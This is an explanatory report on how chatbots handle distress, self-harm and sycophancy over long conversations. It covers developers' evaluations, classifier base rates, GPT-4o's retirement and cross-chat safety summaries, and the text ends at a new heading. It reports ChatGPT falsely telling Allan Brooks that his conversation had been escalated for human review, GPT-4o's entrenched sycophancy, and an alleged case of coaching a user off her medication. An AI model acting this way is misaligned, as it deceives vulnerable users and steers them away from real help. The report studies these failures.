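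It is hard to say how much this helps in a long conversation with a distressed user. The prompts covered wrongdoing, sexual content, hate speech and private data, but not self-harm. The researchers broke down the results by intent and type of harm, not by conversation length. Judging the content of a reply is also harder when its danger depends on the reader. General information about a medicine may be harmless to most people but dangerous to someone who talked about suicide an hour earlier. Under OpenAI's policy on wrongdoing, the model should disengage when a user states a clear intent to cause harm. A similar rule for self-harm would only work if a statement made 100 turns earlier still affected the model's replies.

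### OpenAI's update of 3 October 2025

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, to handle distress better. On 27 October it published results comparing the new version with the one from 15 August. An automated grader checked how often each version behaved as OpenAI wanted in more than 1,000 difficult conversations per category.

| Category | August version | October version |
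|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% |
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27% | 92% |

The gains are large, but the test design probably exaggerates them. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company built the tests around cases its existing models did not yet handle well, so the August version was bound to score badly. The same kind of selection inflated the improvement that Moore and colleagues measured. OpenAI also used its taxonomies both to teach the model and to track its performance, so a high score partly measures how well the model learned OpenAI's own definitions.

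The biggest gains were on the new tests, which covered emotional reliance and mental health. OpenAI reported smaller gains on its existing self-harm tests. The share of acceptable replies rose from 87.4% to 93.3% when users expressed an intent to harm themselves, and from 80.5% to 89.0% when they asked for instructions. Neither document explains how these figures relate to the 77% and 91% in the main announcement.

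Clinicians rated the October model less favorably than the automated grader did. They judged that it gave 52% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o on self-harm, 42% fewer on emotional reliance and 39% fewer on other mental-health conversations. These figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table because GPT-4o is a different baseline. Still, a 97% compliance score is hard to reconcile with a clinical review that found undesired replies fell by a bit less than half, unless GPT-4o was already doing rather well or the clinicians objected to replies the grader accepted.

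OpenAI also estimated that bad replies about self-harm fell by 65% in real use. That estimate covers the retrained model together with other new safeguards, including routing some sensitive conversations to safer models, so the drop can't be attributed to retraining alone.

The most direct result on safeguard decay is OpenAI's one-sentence estimate that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" in a new set of long conversations. OpenAI based these conversations on real scenarios and selected them because they were likely to go wrong. The October 2025 graph that Morrin describes accompanied this estimate and covered requests for self-harm instructions.

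OpenAI did not say how long these conversations were, how many it tested, or who had written the chatbot's earlier replies. It also didn't say whether 95% refers to replies or to whole conversations. If it refers to conversations, one in 20 went wrong; if it refers to replies, and each had an independent 5% chance of failing, about 92% of 50-reply conversations would contain at least one failure. The 95% figure is higher than the 89.0% the same model scored on the existing test of requests for self-harm instructions. Long chats are unlikely to be safer than short ones, so the two sets must differ in difficulty or grading, and comparing their scores can't show whether safeguards weaken as a conversation gets longer.

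The standard for compliance is also unsettled, because the clinicians OpenAI consulted agreed with each other on whether a reply was desirable only 71–77% of the time. Some of that agreement could be luck. If two clinicians each approved half the replies at random, they would agree 50% of the time. Correcting for that level of chance agreement would give a score of about 0.42–0.54, compared with the 0.77 that VERA-MH's clinicians reached on the same scale. A model can therefore learn OpenAI's taxonomy almost perfectly and still give replies that a quarter of competent clinicians would reject.

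A grader may have to choose between two reasonable readings of the same response, as one of OpenAI's own examples shows. A user says they prefer talking to AI over real people. The model thanks them, says it wants to add to what people give them and not replace it, and then asks what makes talking to it feel easier or better. In Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, the columnist objects that the closing question invites the user to compliment the chatbot. A therapist might defend it as a way to learn what the person is missing elsewhere.

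The update made the model slightly worse in other areas. Its score on extremism fell from 93.3% to 92.5%, and its hallucination rate on a test of factual questions rose from 49% to 52%. Because retraining for one problem can worsen other results, a developer has to rerun the whole set of safety tests afterward.

### Anthropic's tests of recovery

In December 2025 Anthropic published results for its Claude models on conversations about suicide and self-harm. It trains these models by reinforcement learning on feedback from people and on data generated from its own ideas about Claude's character, and in-house experts advise on sensitive topics. It ran the tests without Claude's system prompt, so they come closer than most to measuring the effect of training alone. The table shows the share of appropriate responses, and Opus 4.1 is the older model.

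| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Multi-turn conversation | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Continuing a real chat that had gone wrong | 36% | 73% | 91% |

Opus 4.1 and its successor were 1.4 points apart on single messages but 30 points apart over several turns. Someone relying on the single-message test would have concluded that Opus 4.1 needed little more work and that its successor was only slightly better.

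The multi-turn test checks whether Claude asks clarifying questions, offers resources without being overbearing, and avoids refusing too much or sharing too much. Anthropic says the newer models improved partly because they are better at acknowledging a user's beliefs with empathy without reinforcing them. The company didn't report the length of these conversations or scores by turn, so it's unclear from the results whether the safeguards now weaken more slowly or the newer models are simply better from the second message onwards.

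For the last row, Anthropic prefilled each model with real conversations that users had shared through its feedback button, in which older Claude models had sometimes responded badly. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, so a model can evidently learn to change course after bad responses earlier in a conversation. Opus 4.5 did slightly better than in the ordinary multi-turn test and Sonnet 4.5 slightly worse, but the two tests use different conversations, so these differences don't mean much.

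### Warmth and pushback

Anthropic ran a similar test for sycophancy, and the results were far worse. Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5%, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 37%.

Part of the explanation is how Anthropic chose the conversations. For the self-harm test it picked conversations with inappropriate replies, but for this test it used a broad set of older chats without filtering for bad behaviour. Some of these chats presumably needed little or no correction, in which case a perfect model would score well below 100%. The published figures don't show what a good score would be.

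That doesn't explain why Haiku 4.5 corrected course almost four times as often as Opus 4.5. Anthropic thinks the gap probably comes from a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, but found in testing that this could feel excessive to users, so it reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5.

Opus 4.5 did better on other measures of sycophancy. When another Claude model played out worrying scenarios with it over dozens of exchanges, it and the other 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower than Opus 4.1 for sycophancy and for encouraging delusions. The earlier replies in those conversations were the model's own. So Opus 4.5 seldom became sycophantic by itself, but it usually continued a conversation that was already sycophantic when given one. The second result is the relevant one for a user who has spent weeks building a theory with an older model.

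*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) provides independent evidence for the trade-off. Researchers instructed a model to rewrite replies to be more caring and personal without changing any facts. Models trained on the rewritten replies became less reliable and more sycophantic. One plausible reason is that the instructions included validating the user's feelings, and a model trained to validate feelings may also validate the beliefs attached to them.

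But the trade-off can't be absolute, because Anthropic's newer models improved so much on self-harm while remaining empathetic. A chatbot can acknowledge that someone is frightened while denying that anyone is following them. The harder problem is commercial, because users notice within a day or two that a chatbot has become colder, whereas the harm from a chatbot that agrees with them may take months to appear. A developer who trains on user ratings will therefore hear mostly about the coldness.

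### Retiring GPT-4o

Sometimes a developer gives up on repairing a model and withdraws it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) had announced the removal two weeks earlier without mentioning safety. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models now offered the warmth people had liked in GPT-4o.

A Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima has a different emphasis. According to people briefed on the decision, OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they were scrapping GPT-4o partly because they found its potential for harm difficult to contain. People who had worked on the model said OpenAI trained updates to it on millions of comparisons in which users picked the answer they preferred. Its agreeableness therefore came from the main training process, and removing it would have meant undoing much of what made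 the model popular. The model was still sycophantic even after OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update.

OpenAI had already tried once to replace GPT-4o, when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored the older model for paying customers within days after an outcry. The six-month delay in removing it may have caused harm. Ghosts in the Machine's *ChatGPT Coached Her Off the Pills, Suit Says* (2026), a news briefing, summarises a lawsuit by the parents of a 31-year-old woman with epilepsy. They allege that ChatGPT persuaded their daughter to taper her seizure medication and hide this from her neurologist. She had been using GPT-4o, and died the day before OpenAI removed it.

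Even then, software developers could still use the model through OpenAI's API, which lets outside programs call its models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were recreating their chatbot this way. A home-made version lacks ChatGPT's product safeguards, such as reminders to take a break, so the most attached users may have moved to a less protected chatbot. OpenAI plans to shut down the remaining standard text versions of GPT-4o in the API on 14 January 2027, eleven months after ChatGPT users lost it.

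Some users have remained attached to GPT-4o after its removal. Stephanie Johnson, a psychologist interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, said some users could feel something like grief for a friend, because they were losing the support system they relied on. One user told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt. Whether or not the model deserves the credit, abruptly removing something a suicidal person depends on carries its own risk. OpenAI has published no figures on how these users fared afterwards.

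Some were still campaigning eight months later. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an October 2026 proposal that OpenAI release GPT-4o's weights as an archive. Releasing them would permanently undo the repair, because OpenAI could neither retrain nor withdraw copies that people run themselves.

Old conversations also survive. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, a help page, says that existing chats continue with a newer model by default. A user can reopen and continue a conversation in which GPT-4o repeatedly agreed with them, and the new model will treat those replies as its own. Prefilling tests imitate this situation, but without a real person in the conversation. Anthropic's scores of 91% on self-harm and 10% on sycophancy suggest that a successor could handle an open crisis in such a chat much better than a shared delusion, though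 OpenAI's models may behave differently.

The successors also have settings for warmth and enthusiasm, which OpenAI added in response to GPT-4o's admirers. A safety score for the default personality may not hold for the warmest one. Scores also become outdated quickly. OpenAI retired GPT-5 Instant, the model behind the October results, from ChatGPT a little over four months after the update, on the same day as GPT-4o.

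## Checking risk again at every turn

Even a well-trained model gives some bad replies, and nobody can predict which users will receive them. Developers therefore also check for risk during conversations. These checks run alongside the model, so developers can change them without retraining it, and the checks can respond to a dangerous turn that the model handles badly.

### From a new message to a risk level

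Each time the user sends a message, a classifier assesses it, and the software combines the result with signals from earlier in the conversation to update a risk level. The software then chooses an action for that level and applies a rule for when the level may come down.

A safe-or-unsafe label would be too crude for rechecking risk at every turn, because warning signs often build up slowly and some responses have much greater downsides than others. ThroughLine, which supplies Anthropic's helpline listings, offers developers a guide with a four-level scale that matches warning signs to responses.

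An invented example shows why the earlier signals matter. Someone uses a chatbot to develop a business idea. At turn 4 they mention cancelling dinner with a friend to keep working. At turn 11 they say they slept three hours and have never felt better. At turn 19 they complain that their sister is worried and doesn't understand what they've found. At turn 26 they ask for help with a resignation letter.

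A classifier that reads these messages separately would pass all four. Together they could describe the start of a manic episode, in which people sleep little, feel unusually capable and make risky decisions. They could also describe an excited founder with a deadline, so the system shouldn't treat turn 26 as an emergency. It might note the lack of sleep at turn 11 and move up one level at turn 19. The chatbot could then help draft the letter, ask about the user's sleep and suggest waiting a few days before sending it.

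The rest of a conversation can also make an alarming message look safer. In *SuiChat-CN*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese group chats about suicide. In one excerpt, psychologists gave a low risk rating to a message that mentioned suicide, because a friend's reply showed that the writer was upset about losing a game. In another, they rated a harmless-looking message as high-risk because of what the same person had written around it. Of the high-risk excerpts, 37.6% contained only indirect signals, which a search for obvious words would miss.

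The measured benefit of context is smaller than those examples suggest. Of the 21 models Wang and colleagues list, 18 scored lower when they saw only the suspicious message. GPT-5's score fell from 72.0 to 69.2 out of 100, and three models did better without the context. Extra text gives a classifier more evidence, but the classifier can also misread it. The chats also came from groups devoted to suicide, where a message on its own is more suspicious than it would be elsewhere.

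In the sycophancy cases, the chatbot's agreement was part of the danger, and a classifier that reads only the user's messages could miss it. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) describes a feasibility study in which a general-purpose Claude model checks each user message, and then each reply, for signs that the user is forming a one-sided relationship with the chatbot. Each check takes into account the whole earlier dialogue.

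### What a higher risk level can change

The mildest response is a more careful reply, which the software can prompt by adding an instruction to the model's input. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), a published system prompt dated 9 November, tells Claude that the company may send it a reminder when a classifier fires. It lists six types of reminder, and none of their names refers to self-harm or distress.

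Guidance differs on what a careful reply should contain. In the same prompt, Anthropic tells Claude to express concern and offer resources if it suspects a crisis, but to avoid asking "safety assessment questions". The clinicians behind VERA-MH want a chatbot to ask about suicide risk, and Judd and colleagues cite evidence that asking does no harm. Anthropic's rule may make sense for a product with no clinician to act on the answers, but a chatbot that never asks will have less information for its next risk check.

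The software can also block a reply, and OpenAI has described using classifiers this way. Blocking suits cases where the danger lies in a specific piece of information, but it is less suitable when the user is in distress. *MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026) argues that shutting down a conversation about mental health can itself be a safety failure, because it can cut someone off from support and discourage them from speaking up again. If the software blocks a reply to someone in distress, it therefore needs to send a supportive one instead.

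Routing hands the conversation to a different model. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it was moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. The new model continues from the earlier replies, so routing works only if that model can depart from them, as the newer Claude models mostly did in Anthropic's self-harm test. A user attached to the first model may notice the switch and resent it.

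Anthropic routes some requests from its Fable 5 models to Opus 5, but in explaining why, it mentions cybersecurity and not distress. Anthropic says the routing happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes affects harmless requests.

According to *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026), Google's Gemini chatbot responds to signs of a suicide or self-harm crisis with a panel that lets the user call, text or chat with a crisis line in one touch. The option stays on screen for the rest of the conversation. Anthropic shows a similar banner on Claude.ai, with ThroughLine's listings for more than 170 countries, but doesn't say how long the banner stays.

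The product displays the button, so the button can't fade over a long conversation the way an instruction to the model can. But it doesn't change the chatbot's replies, and a user could ignore it for hours while the chatbot continues to agree with a delusion. The button is therefore best used alongside better replies.

Human review is the slowest and most intrusive response. A person can weigh details that a classifier would miss, but may read the conversation hours after the user needed help. Anthropic reports that if a user says they are under 18, a classifier flags the conversation for review, and that the company disables accounts it confirms belong to minors. Reading the messages of someone in distress is more intrusive than checking an age, so the alert that triggers it needs to be more reliable.

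### How often the classifiers are wrong

Farinhas and colleagues built MindGuard at Sword Health, a health-technology company. It labels each user message as safe, a self-harm risk or a risk to others, and it takes the earlier turns into account. They trained it on 5,812 user messages from simulated therapy chats. To test it, ten psychologists played patients in conversations with a therapy chatbot, and three other psychologists labelled 1,134 of the user messages, across 67 conversations.

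If the developer sets such a classifier to flag more messages, it catches more of the unsafe ones but also wrongly flags more safe ones. The table shows the share of safe messages that each classifier flagged when set to catch 90% or 95% of the unsafe ones. The other two classifiers are general-purpose ones from Meta and OpenAI, and the number in each name gives the model's size in billions of parameters.

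| Classifier | False alarms at 90% detection | False alarms at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| MindGuard 8B | 3.1% | 5.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.6% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 8.4% | 13.3% |

MindGuard did better than a model 15 times its size, and its small size is useful because a check has to finish before the user gets a reply. But only about 42 of the test messages (3.7%) were unsafe. Catching 95% of them instead of 90% means catching about two more messages, so the exact figures could easily change with a different set of conversations.

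The researchers also connected MindGuard to chatbots so that an alert sent the chatbot an instruction to respond to the crisis. They ran 725 simulated conversations in which the user raised a crisis at a planned point. With GLM-4.6 as the chatbot, a smaller version of MindGuard cut the share of missed crises from 25.1% to 7.6%. The share of conversations in which the chatbot engaged harmfully with the crisis fell from 13.7% to 3.3%.

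That is good evidence that an alert can improve a reply, but the test was fairly easy for the classifier. The simulated user introduced explicit crisis material at one moment, which is easier to spot than four mild hints spread over 26 turns. GLM-4.6 also both labelled the classifier's training data and judged the final results, so the classifier may have learned to match that model's criteria for a crisis.

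MindGuard may also work less well in long conversations. Farinhas and colleagues limited each training input to 4,096 tokens (small pieces of text), or roughly 3,000 English words. A 300-turn chat is far longer. A developer could give the classifier the latest turns plus the running risk level, but would have to test whether that preserves enough of the history.

The CRADLE-Dialogue benchmark tests whether a model can tell when a conversation becomes risky. A language model generated its 600 dialogues from real Reddit posts, and clinicians labelled them. An "alert" marks an early, ambiguous sign of risk, and a "confirm" marks the message at which a specific crisis, such as suicidal thoughts or domestic violence, becomes clear. Of the 226 dialogues with an alert, 203 also had a confirm, partly because most of the chosen posts described a crisis.

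The models could see only the conversation so far, as in a real product. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score. It found 63% of the labels at the right message, and its score implies that only about half of the labels it assigned were correct. It found 77% when the scoring ignored position and counted the right crisis anywhere in the dialogue. Qwen2.5-72B found slightly more labels at the right message (65%), but it wrongly flagged 24.5% of the unlabeled user messages.

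The strict scoring counts a label as wrong if it comes one message late or puts a present danger in the past, although either label could still be useful in a product. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But every model was weakest on the early alerts, which are the main reason to check at every turn. Judging a whole conversation afterwards is easier, but by then it is too late to change a reply.

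Models agree much more on the simpler question of whether a message shows any crisis. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 disagreed on only 204 of 3,000 items. But Claude had a lower threshold than GPT-5, flagging 16.2% of the items compared with 10.7%. A developer who replaced GPT-5 with Claude would have to handle about 50% more alerts for the same messages.

Models can also agree and be wrong, because they can miss the same signs. In one CRADLE-Dialogue example, a user says they have been "clean" for 100 days. The clinicians labelled this as a sign of an earlier crisis, and all the models missed it.

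### Why most alerts are false

MindGuard's false-alarm rate is the share of *safe messages* that it flags. A developer deciding how to respond also needs to know what share of its *alerts* are correct, which depends heavily on how rare the risk is.

OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose a classifier flags 95% of those messages (its sensitivity) and passes 99% of the others (its specificity). The table shows how it would classify a million messages.

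| | Risk present | No risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 475 | 9,995 | 10,470 |
| No alert | 25 | 989,505 | 989,530 |
| Total | 500 | 999,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 475 of the 10,470 alerts are correct, or about 4.5%. The classifier produces 21 false alarms for each correct alert because safe messages are so much more common than unsafe ones. OpenAI compares its task to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

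This is why a classifier's results in a therapy app don't carry over to a general chatbot. At its 95% setting, about 40% of MindGuard's alerts in its own test would be correct. If its error rates stayed the same but only 0.05% of messages carried risk, which is OpenAI's figure, fewer than 1% of its alerts would be correct.

The arithmetic also shows how hard it is to measure the level of risk. If OpenAI had counted every alert from the classifier in the table as a real case, it would have reported that 1.05% of messages carried risk, 21 times the true figure. The company warns that small differences in measurement can significantly affect its numbers.

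Combining signals makes alerts more reliable. In the example, the odds that a message carries risk start at 1 to 1,999. An alert multiplies them by the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate:

0.95 ÷ 0.01 = 95

The odds after one alert are therefore 95 to 1,999, which is the same 4.5% probability. A second, independent alert about the same danger would multiply the odds by 95 again, making them 9,025 to 1,999, a probability of about 82%.

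Alerts in one conversation are rarely independent, though. A novelist working on a scene about suicide could set off the same false alarm at every turn, and the tenth alert would add almost no evidence to the first. A different kind of evidence, such as a mention of lost sleep or the result of a separately trained classifier, would add more.

A developer can also match the action to the reliability of the alert. A help button is worth showing even if 95% of the people who see it don't need it, because it inconveniences them so little. Anthropic's classifier triggers its banner for fictional stories about suicide as well as personal disclosures. Human review is harder to justify with so many false alerts. At two minutes per alert, reviewers would spend nearly 350 hours reading the 10,470 alerts to find 475 messages that mattered.

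### Deciding when the level may fall

A risk level that never comes down will eventually be high for many people who are not at risk. With a 1% false-alarm rate per turn and independent errors, 63% of harmless conversations would trigger at least one alert within 100 turns. Clustered errors would lower that share, but it would still grow as conversations got longer.

Letting the risk level fall after one calm message would be worse. Someone who has disclosed suicidal thoughts may spend the next ten turns on homework without being any safer. If the homework resets the level, the system will interpret their next ambiguous message as though the disclosure had never happened.

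Google keeps the help option available until the conversation ends. Anthropic's instructions to Claude take a similar approach to certain subjects. If a user shows signs of disordered eating, Claude shouldn't give precise diet or exercise figures for the rest of the conversation. After it refuses a request for child-safety reasons, it should treat every later request in that conversation with extreme caution.

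Rules like these work only if the model still applies them 200 turns later, and because of safeguard decay, it may not. The surrounding software can avoid this weakness by storing a risk level outside the conversation. It can track the risk level from turn to turn, and then either remind the model or act on its own.

A sensible compromise would be to leave the less intrusive measures on and let the more intrusive ones lapse after a long run of low-risk messages. Testing should determine how long that run needs to be. The decision to let measures lapse also shouldn't depend on the user's verb tense. In another CRADLE-Dialogue example, a user described continuing abuse in the past tense, and the models labelled it as over.

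Any risk level tied to a single conversation disappears when the user opens a new one. OpenAI's safety summaries are meant to fill that gap.

### Alerts that lead nowhere

In May 2025, ChatGPT persuaded a user named Allan Brooks that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. The conversation lasted nearly a month and ran to over a million words. Afterward, Brooks was shaken and worried that he had an undiagnosed mental disorder, according to Fortune (2025).

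Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission. He used classifiers that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had built to study users' emotional well-being and had released in March, two months before the episode. In a sample of 200 messages, the classifiers labelled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement". According to Futurism, they labelled more than 90% as affirming that Brooks was unique.

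Those rates come from one conversation that Adler already knew had gone wrong. Without the rates for ordinary chats, we cannot tell how well the classifiers would have picked this one out. If ChatGPT also agreed unwaveringly with 60% of the people who asked it to tidy up a spreadsheet, a threshold low enough to catch Brooks's conversation early would have flagged many of theirs too.

The classifiers existed and could detect the pattern, but they didn't help Brooks. OpenAI had called the work a first step and hadn't committed to using the tools, according to the news report *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*. Raine's lawyers allege a similar failure in the moderation system that OpenAI was already running. In both cases, more accurate detection wouldn't have helped unless the product acted on the result.

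When Brooks then said OpenAI needed to know what had happened, ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally", and later said the conversation was awaiting human review as a serious incident. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, reports that none of this was true. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't send a conversation for human review or see whether an automatic system has flagged it.

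A false promise of this kind is dangerous because someone who thinks staff are already reviewing their case has less reason to look for help elsewhere. Adler recommends giving the chatbot an accurate, current list of its own features and regularly testing whether it describes them honestly. A developer could add this check to the multi-turn safety tests by having a simulated user ask for a human at turn 100.

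Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff and described serious psychological harm. They replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT used for him and managing its stored memories. When he objected, he received a general message about chatbots making mistakes. His report was more reliable than a classifier's alert because it came from the user, who offered the full transcripts. To act on it, support staff would have needed a way to pass it to someone who could change the product, and Adler found no sign in the emails that they had done so.

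### Anthropic's long conversation reminder

Another approach is to repeat the model's instructions late in the chat. Anthropic adds a block of text, called the long conversation reminder, to the end of a user's message. This addresses dilution directly by putting the instructions beside the newest message.

Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026), a system prompt from January, says the reminder exists "to help Claude remember its instructions over long conversations". The Opus 5 prompt from November still lists it and tells Claude to follow it when relevant and otherwise continue as normal. So the reminder was in use a month ago, at least in some chats. Anthropic's *System prompts* page says the company publishes one version of each current model's core prompt and uses unpublished versions in other chats, including those with web search turned on.

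These prompts describe the reminder but don't include its text or what triggers it. Users saw some of its wording in the reasoning that Claude displays before a reply. *The Long Conversation Problem*, Fitzgerald's article for a design magazine, quotes several sentences instructing Claude never to open by praising a question or idea, to evaluate theories critically instead of automatically agreeing, and to avoid reinforcing beliefs that might be symptoms of mania or psychosis.

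The sentence about mania and psychosis closely matches one in Anthropic's January prompt, so it is very probably genuine. The rest comes from user reports, and Anthropic may have rewritten the reminder since.

Fitzgerald complains that the reminder makes Claude misread ordinary users. He describes people doing serious intellectual work who suddenly saw Claude receive instructions to look for signs of mental illness and flaws in their thinking. Claude then became colder, and they felt that the company was treating them as suspicious just for having a long conversation. One user said that every long enough chat turned into an argument about the reminder.

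The article is polemical and relies on anecdotes, with no figures on how many people had this experience. Its main remedy is also odd, since hiding the instructions from users wouldn't stop Claude from misjudging them. Its objection to using length as a trigger is stronger. Most people who have long conversations about novels, software or philosophy aren't delusional. If the reminder reaches everyone whose conversation passes a certain length, it has the same base-rate problem as a classifier that flags every long chat.

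Some of the instructions could do more harm than others to someone who doesn't need them. Almost any user benefits from less flattery. Telling a model to look for signs of psychosis is riskier, because it may then mistake an unusual but reasonable argument for a symptom.

Anthropic's published prompts partly guard against this. The January and November versions both say that reasonable disagreements with Claude don't count as detachment from reality. The November version adds that when Claude raises a concern about someone's mental health, it should be kind and avoid "recounting or auditing the conversation". That should reduce the arguments Fitzgerald's users complained about, whether or not their complaints prompted the change.

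Anthropic's descriptions of the reminder don't measure how well it works. The self-harm tests the company published in December 2025 don't either, because they measured the model without its system prompt. A useful test would continue the same long conversations with and without the reminder. Half would involve a user with growing delusions and half a user with an ambitious but sound idea, to show how many people the reminder helps and how many it insults.

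## Carrying warning signs from one chat to the next

Suppose someone tells a chatbot on Monday that they see no reason to carry on. The chatbot responds well and gives them a crisis line. On Wednesday they open a new chat and ask for help writing an advert to find their dog a new home. Most people who ask for that are moving house or have an allergy, but for this person, giving away a pet could be a sign of preparing to die. The new chat contains only the request for an advert, so the chatbot writes a cheerful one.

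Checking risk at every turn can't catch warning signs from an earlier chat if that chat is missing from the model's input. Judd and colleagues found that when a fictional client's first message mentioned past suicidal thoughts, the model acknowledged the risk 27% of the time. The odds of it doing so rose by 62% roughly every two turns as the client disclosed more. At that pace, 27% would become about 61% by the seventh turn, but opening a new chat would put the person back at the start.

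Earlier context can also improve a reply that is already safe. In one of the self-harm conversations that Stamatis and colleagues audited, the Ash chatbot calmed the user down but gave no crisis resources. The user had received them seven days earlier and received them again three days later. The auditors still counted the conversation as a failure, which was the cautious choice. But a chatbot with access to the earlier chat could have asked whether the user had called the crisis line, which may be more useful than repeating the number.

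### How safety summaries work

In April 2026, OpenAI acknowledged in *Our commitment to community safety* that a pattern across conversations can reveal a danger that no single message shows. The company described its repair on 14 May in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*. It calls the repair a safety summary, a short, temporary note about earlier warning signs that is used only in serious cases.

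A model trained for safety reasoning writes the note. If a later chat raises a serious concern and the note is relevant, ChatGPT takes it into account when replying. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to use the note to, for example, calm the situation, withhold dangerous details or suggest something safer. Since ChatGPT's model keeps nothing between chats, the note presumably reaches it as extra text in its input.

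In the dog example, the note might record that on Monday the user said they saw no reason to live but mentioned no plan. ChatGPT could then help with the advert and ask how the person has been since Monday. It isn't clear that OpenAI's system would use a note for such a mild request, because the company has described its rules only in outline.

| | What OpenAI disclosed | What it left unspecified |
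|---|---|---|
| Writing a note | Only in rare, high-risk situations involving suicide, self-harm or harm to others | The threshold, and whether weak signs from several chats can add up to a note |
| Contents | Brief facts that matter for safety | The maximum length, and whether a note can quote the user or name other people |
| Use | Only when relevant to a serious safety concern | How the system judges relevance |
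| Expiry | After a limited time | The number of days, and whether a new warning sign extends it |

OpenAI says psychiatrists and psychologists advised it on when to create a note, how much earlier context to include and how long the model should consider it. Presumably, then, the company has specific rules and has chosen not to publish them. It has a reasonable case for keeping the threshold for creating a note private, since someone planning violence could try to stay below it. It has a much weaker case for not telling a person who has disclosed suicidal thoughts how long the model will consider the note.

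It is hard to choose when a note should expire. Adam Raine's conversations about suicide went on for months, so a note that lasted a week could have expired between warning signs, but one that lasted a year would still affect replies to people who had recovered long before.

The model that writes the note also has to decide what to keep before anyone knows what the user will ask next. For the Ash user who invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm, a note saying only that the user had discussed self-harm would be accurate, but it wouldn't help the model interpret a coded message in a later chat. The note would need to include the key to the code, which could easily look too minor to keep.

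OpenAI says the summaries are separate from ordinary memory and not meant for personalization. They cover only self-harm and harm to others, so someone whose delusion or attachment to the chatbot grows over 30 short chats may never trigger one, even though ordinary memory could carry the delusion into each new chat.

### The published results

OpenAI tested the May update on difficult conversations designed to imitate high-risk situations, and measured how often the model gave the intended safe response. It reported these improvements:

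| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long chat | 50% | 16% |
| Several chats, using GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

Only the second row is evidence about carrying warning signs between chats. The first row measures how well ChatGPT recognises danger building up within one conversation, which the update also addressed through new policies and training. Even the second row may combine the effect of the notes with the effect of training the model to use them.

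OpenAI did not publish the rates before or after the update, so nobody outside the company can tell how safe the model became. The table below shows three invented cases, each of which a company could describe as a 50% improvement.

| Safe-response rate | Relative rise in safe responses | Rise in percentage points | Fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 60% | 50% | 20 | 33% |
| 60% to 90% | 50% | 30 | 75% |
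| 80% to 90% | 12.5% | 10 | 50% |

The model still fails 40% of the time in the first case but only 10% in the second, although the relative rise is the same. In the third, the failure rate halves from 20% to 10%, which a company could also call a 50% improvement, but the safe-response rate rises by only an eighth, from 80% to 90%.

OpenAI wrote that "safe-response performance improved", which most naturally means a relative rise in safe responses. If so, the figures do reveal something about the starting rates, because no rate can exceed 100%. A rate that rises by half must start at or below 66.7%:

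100% ÷ 1.50 = 66.7%

So in the long self-harm chats, the model must have failed at least a third of the time before the update. By the same arithmetic, it failed at least 28% of the time in the self-harm tests across several chats, and at least 34% in the tests of harm to others. The 16% improvement could have started from a success rate as high as 86%, so it may be small only because there was less left to fix. OpenAI chose these conversations to be hard, so failure rates in ordinary use would be much lower.

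OpenAI does publish actual rates elsewhere. Its August safety report, *GPT-5.6* (2026), gives scores for every reply in the company's long self-harm tests with simulated users. GPT-5.5 Instant kept to the safety policy in 83.9% of replies at launch, 85.2% after an update in May and 96.7% after another in June. From these rates, readers can calculate that the June update raised the safe-response rate by 13.5% and cut failures by 78%, leaving a failure rate of 3.3%.

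The published rates also show that the successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did worse, scoring 90.1% and failing three times as often as the June version. OpenAI called the drop statistically significant, but said it had seen no increase in bad replies about self-harm when it tried the model with real users. The tests behind these scores leave out safeguards outside the model, so they can't show whether safety summaries would have caught the extra failures.

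GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller Luna replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT that month, less than three months after OpenAI published the results for safety summaries. A stored note can outlast a model, but OpenAI has to check that each new model uses it properly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes tests of self-harm and violence that the company also ran with "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from different conversations. It reports significant gains for Astra on all the test sets. To isolate the benefit of the notes, though, a tester would have to compare the same model's scores with and without them.

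### How accurate the notes are

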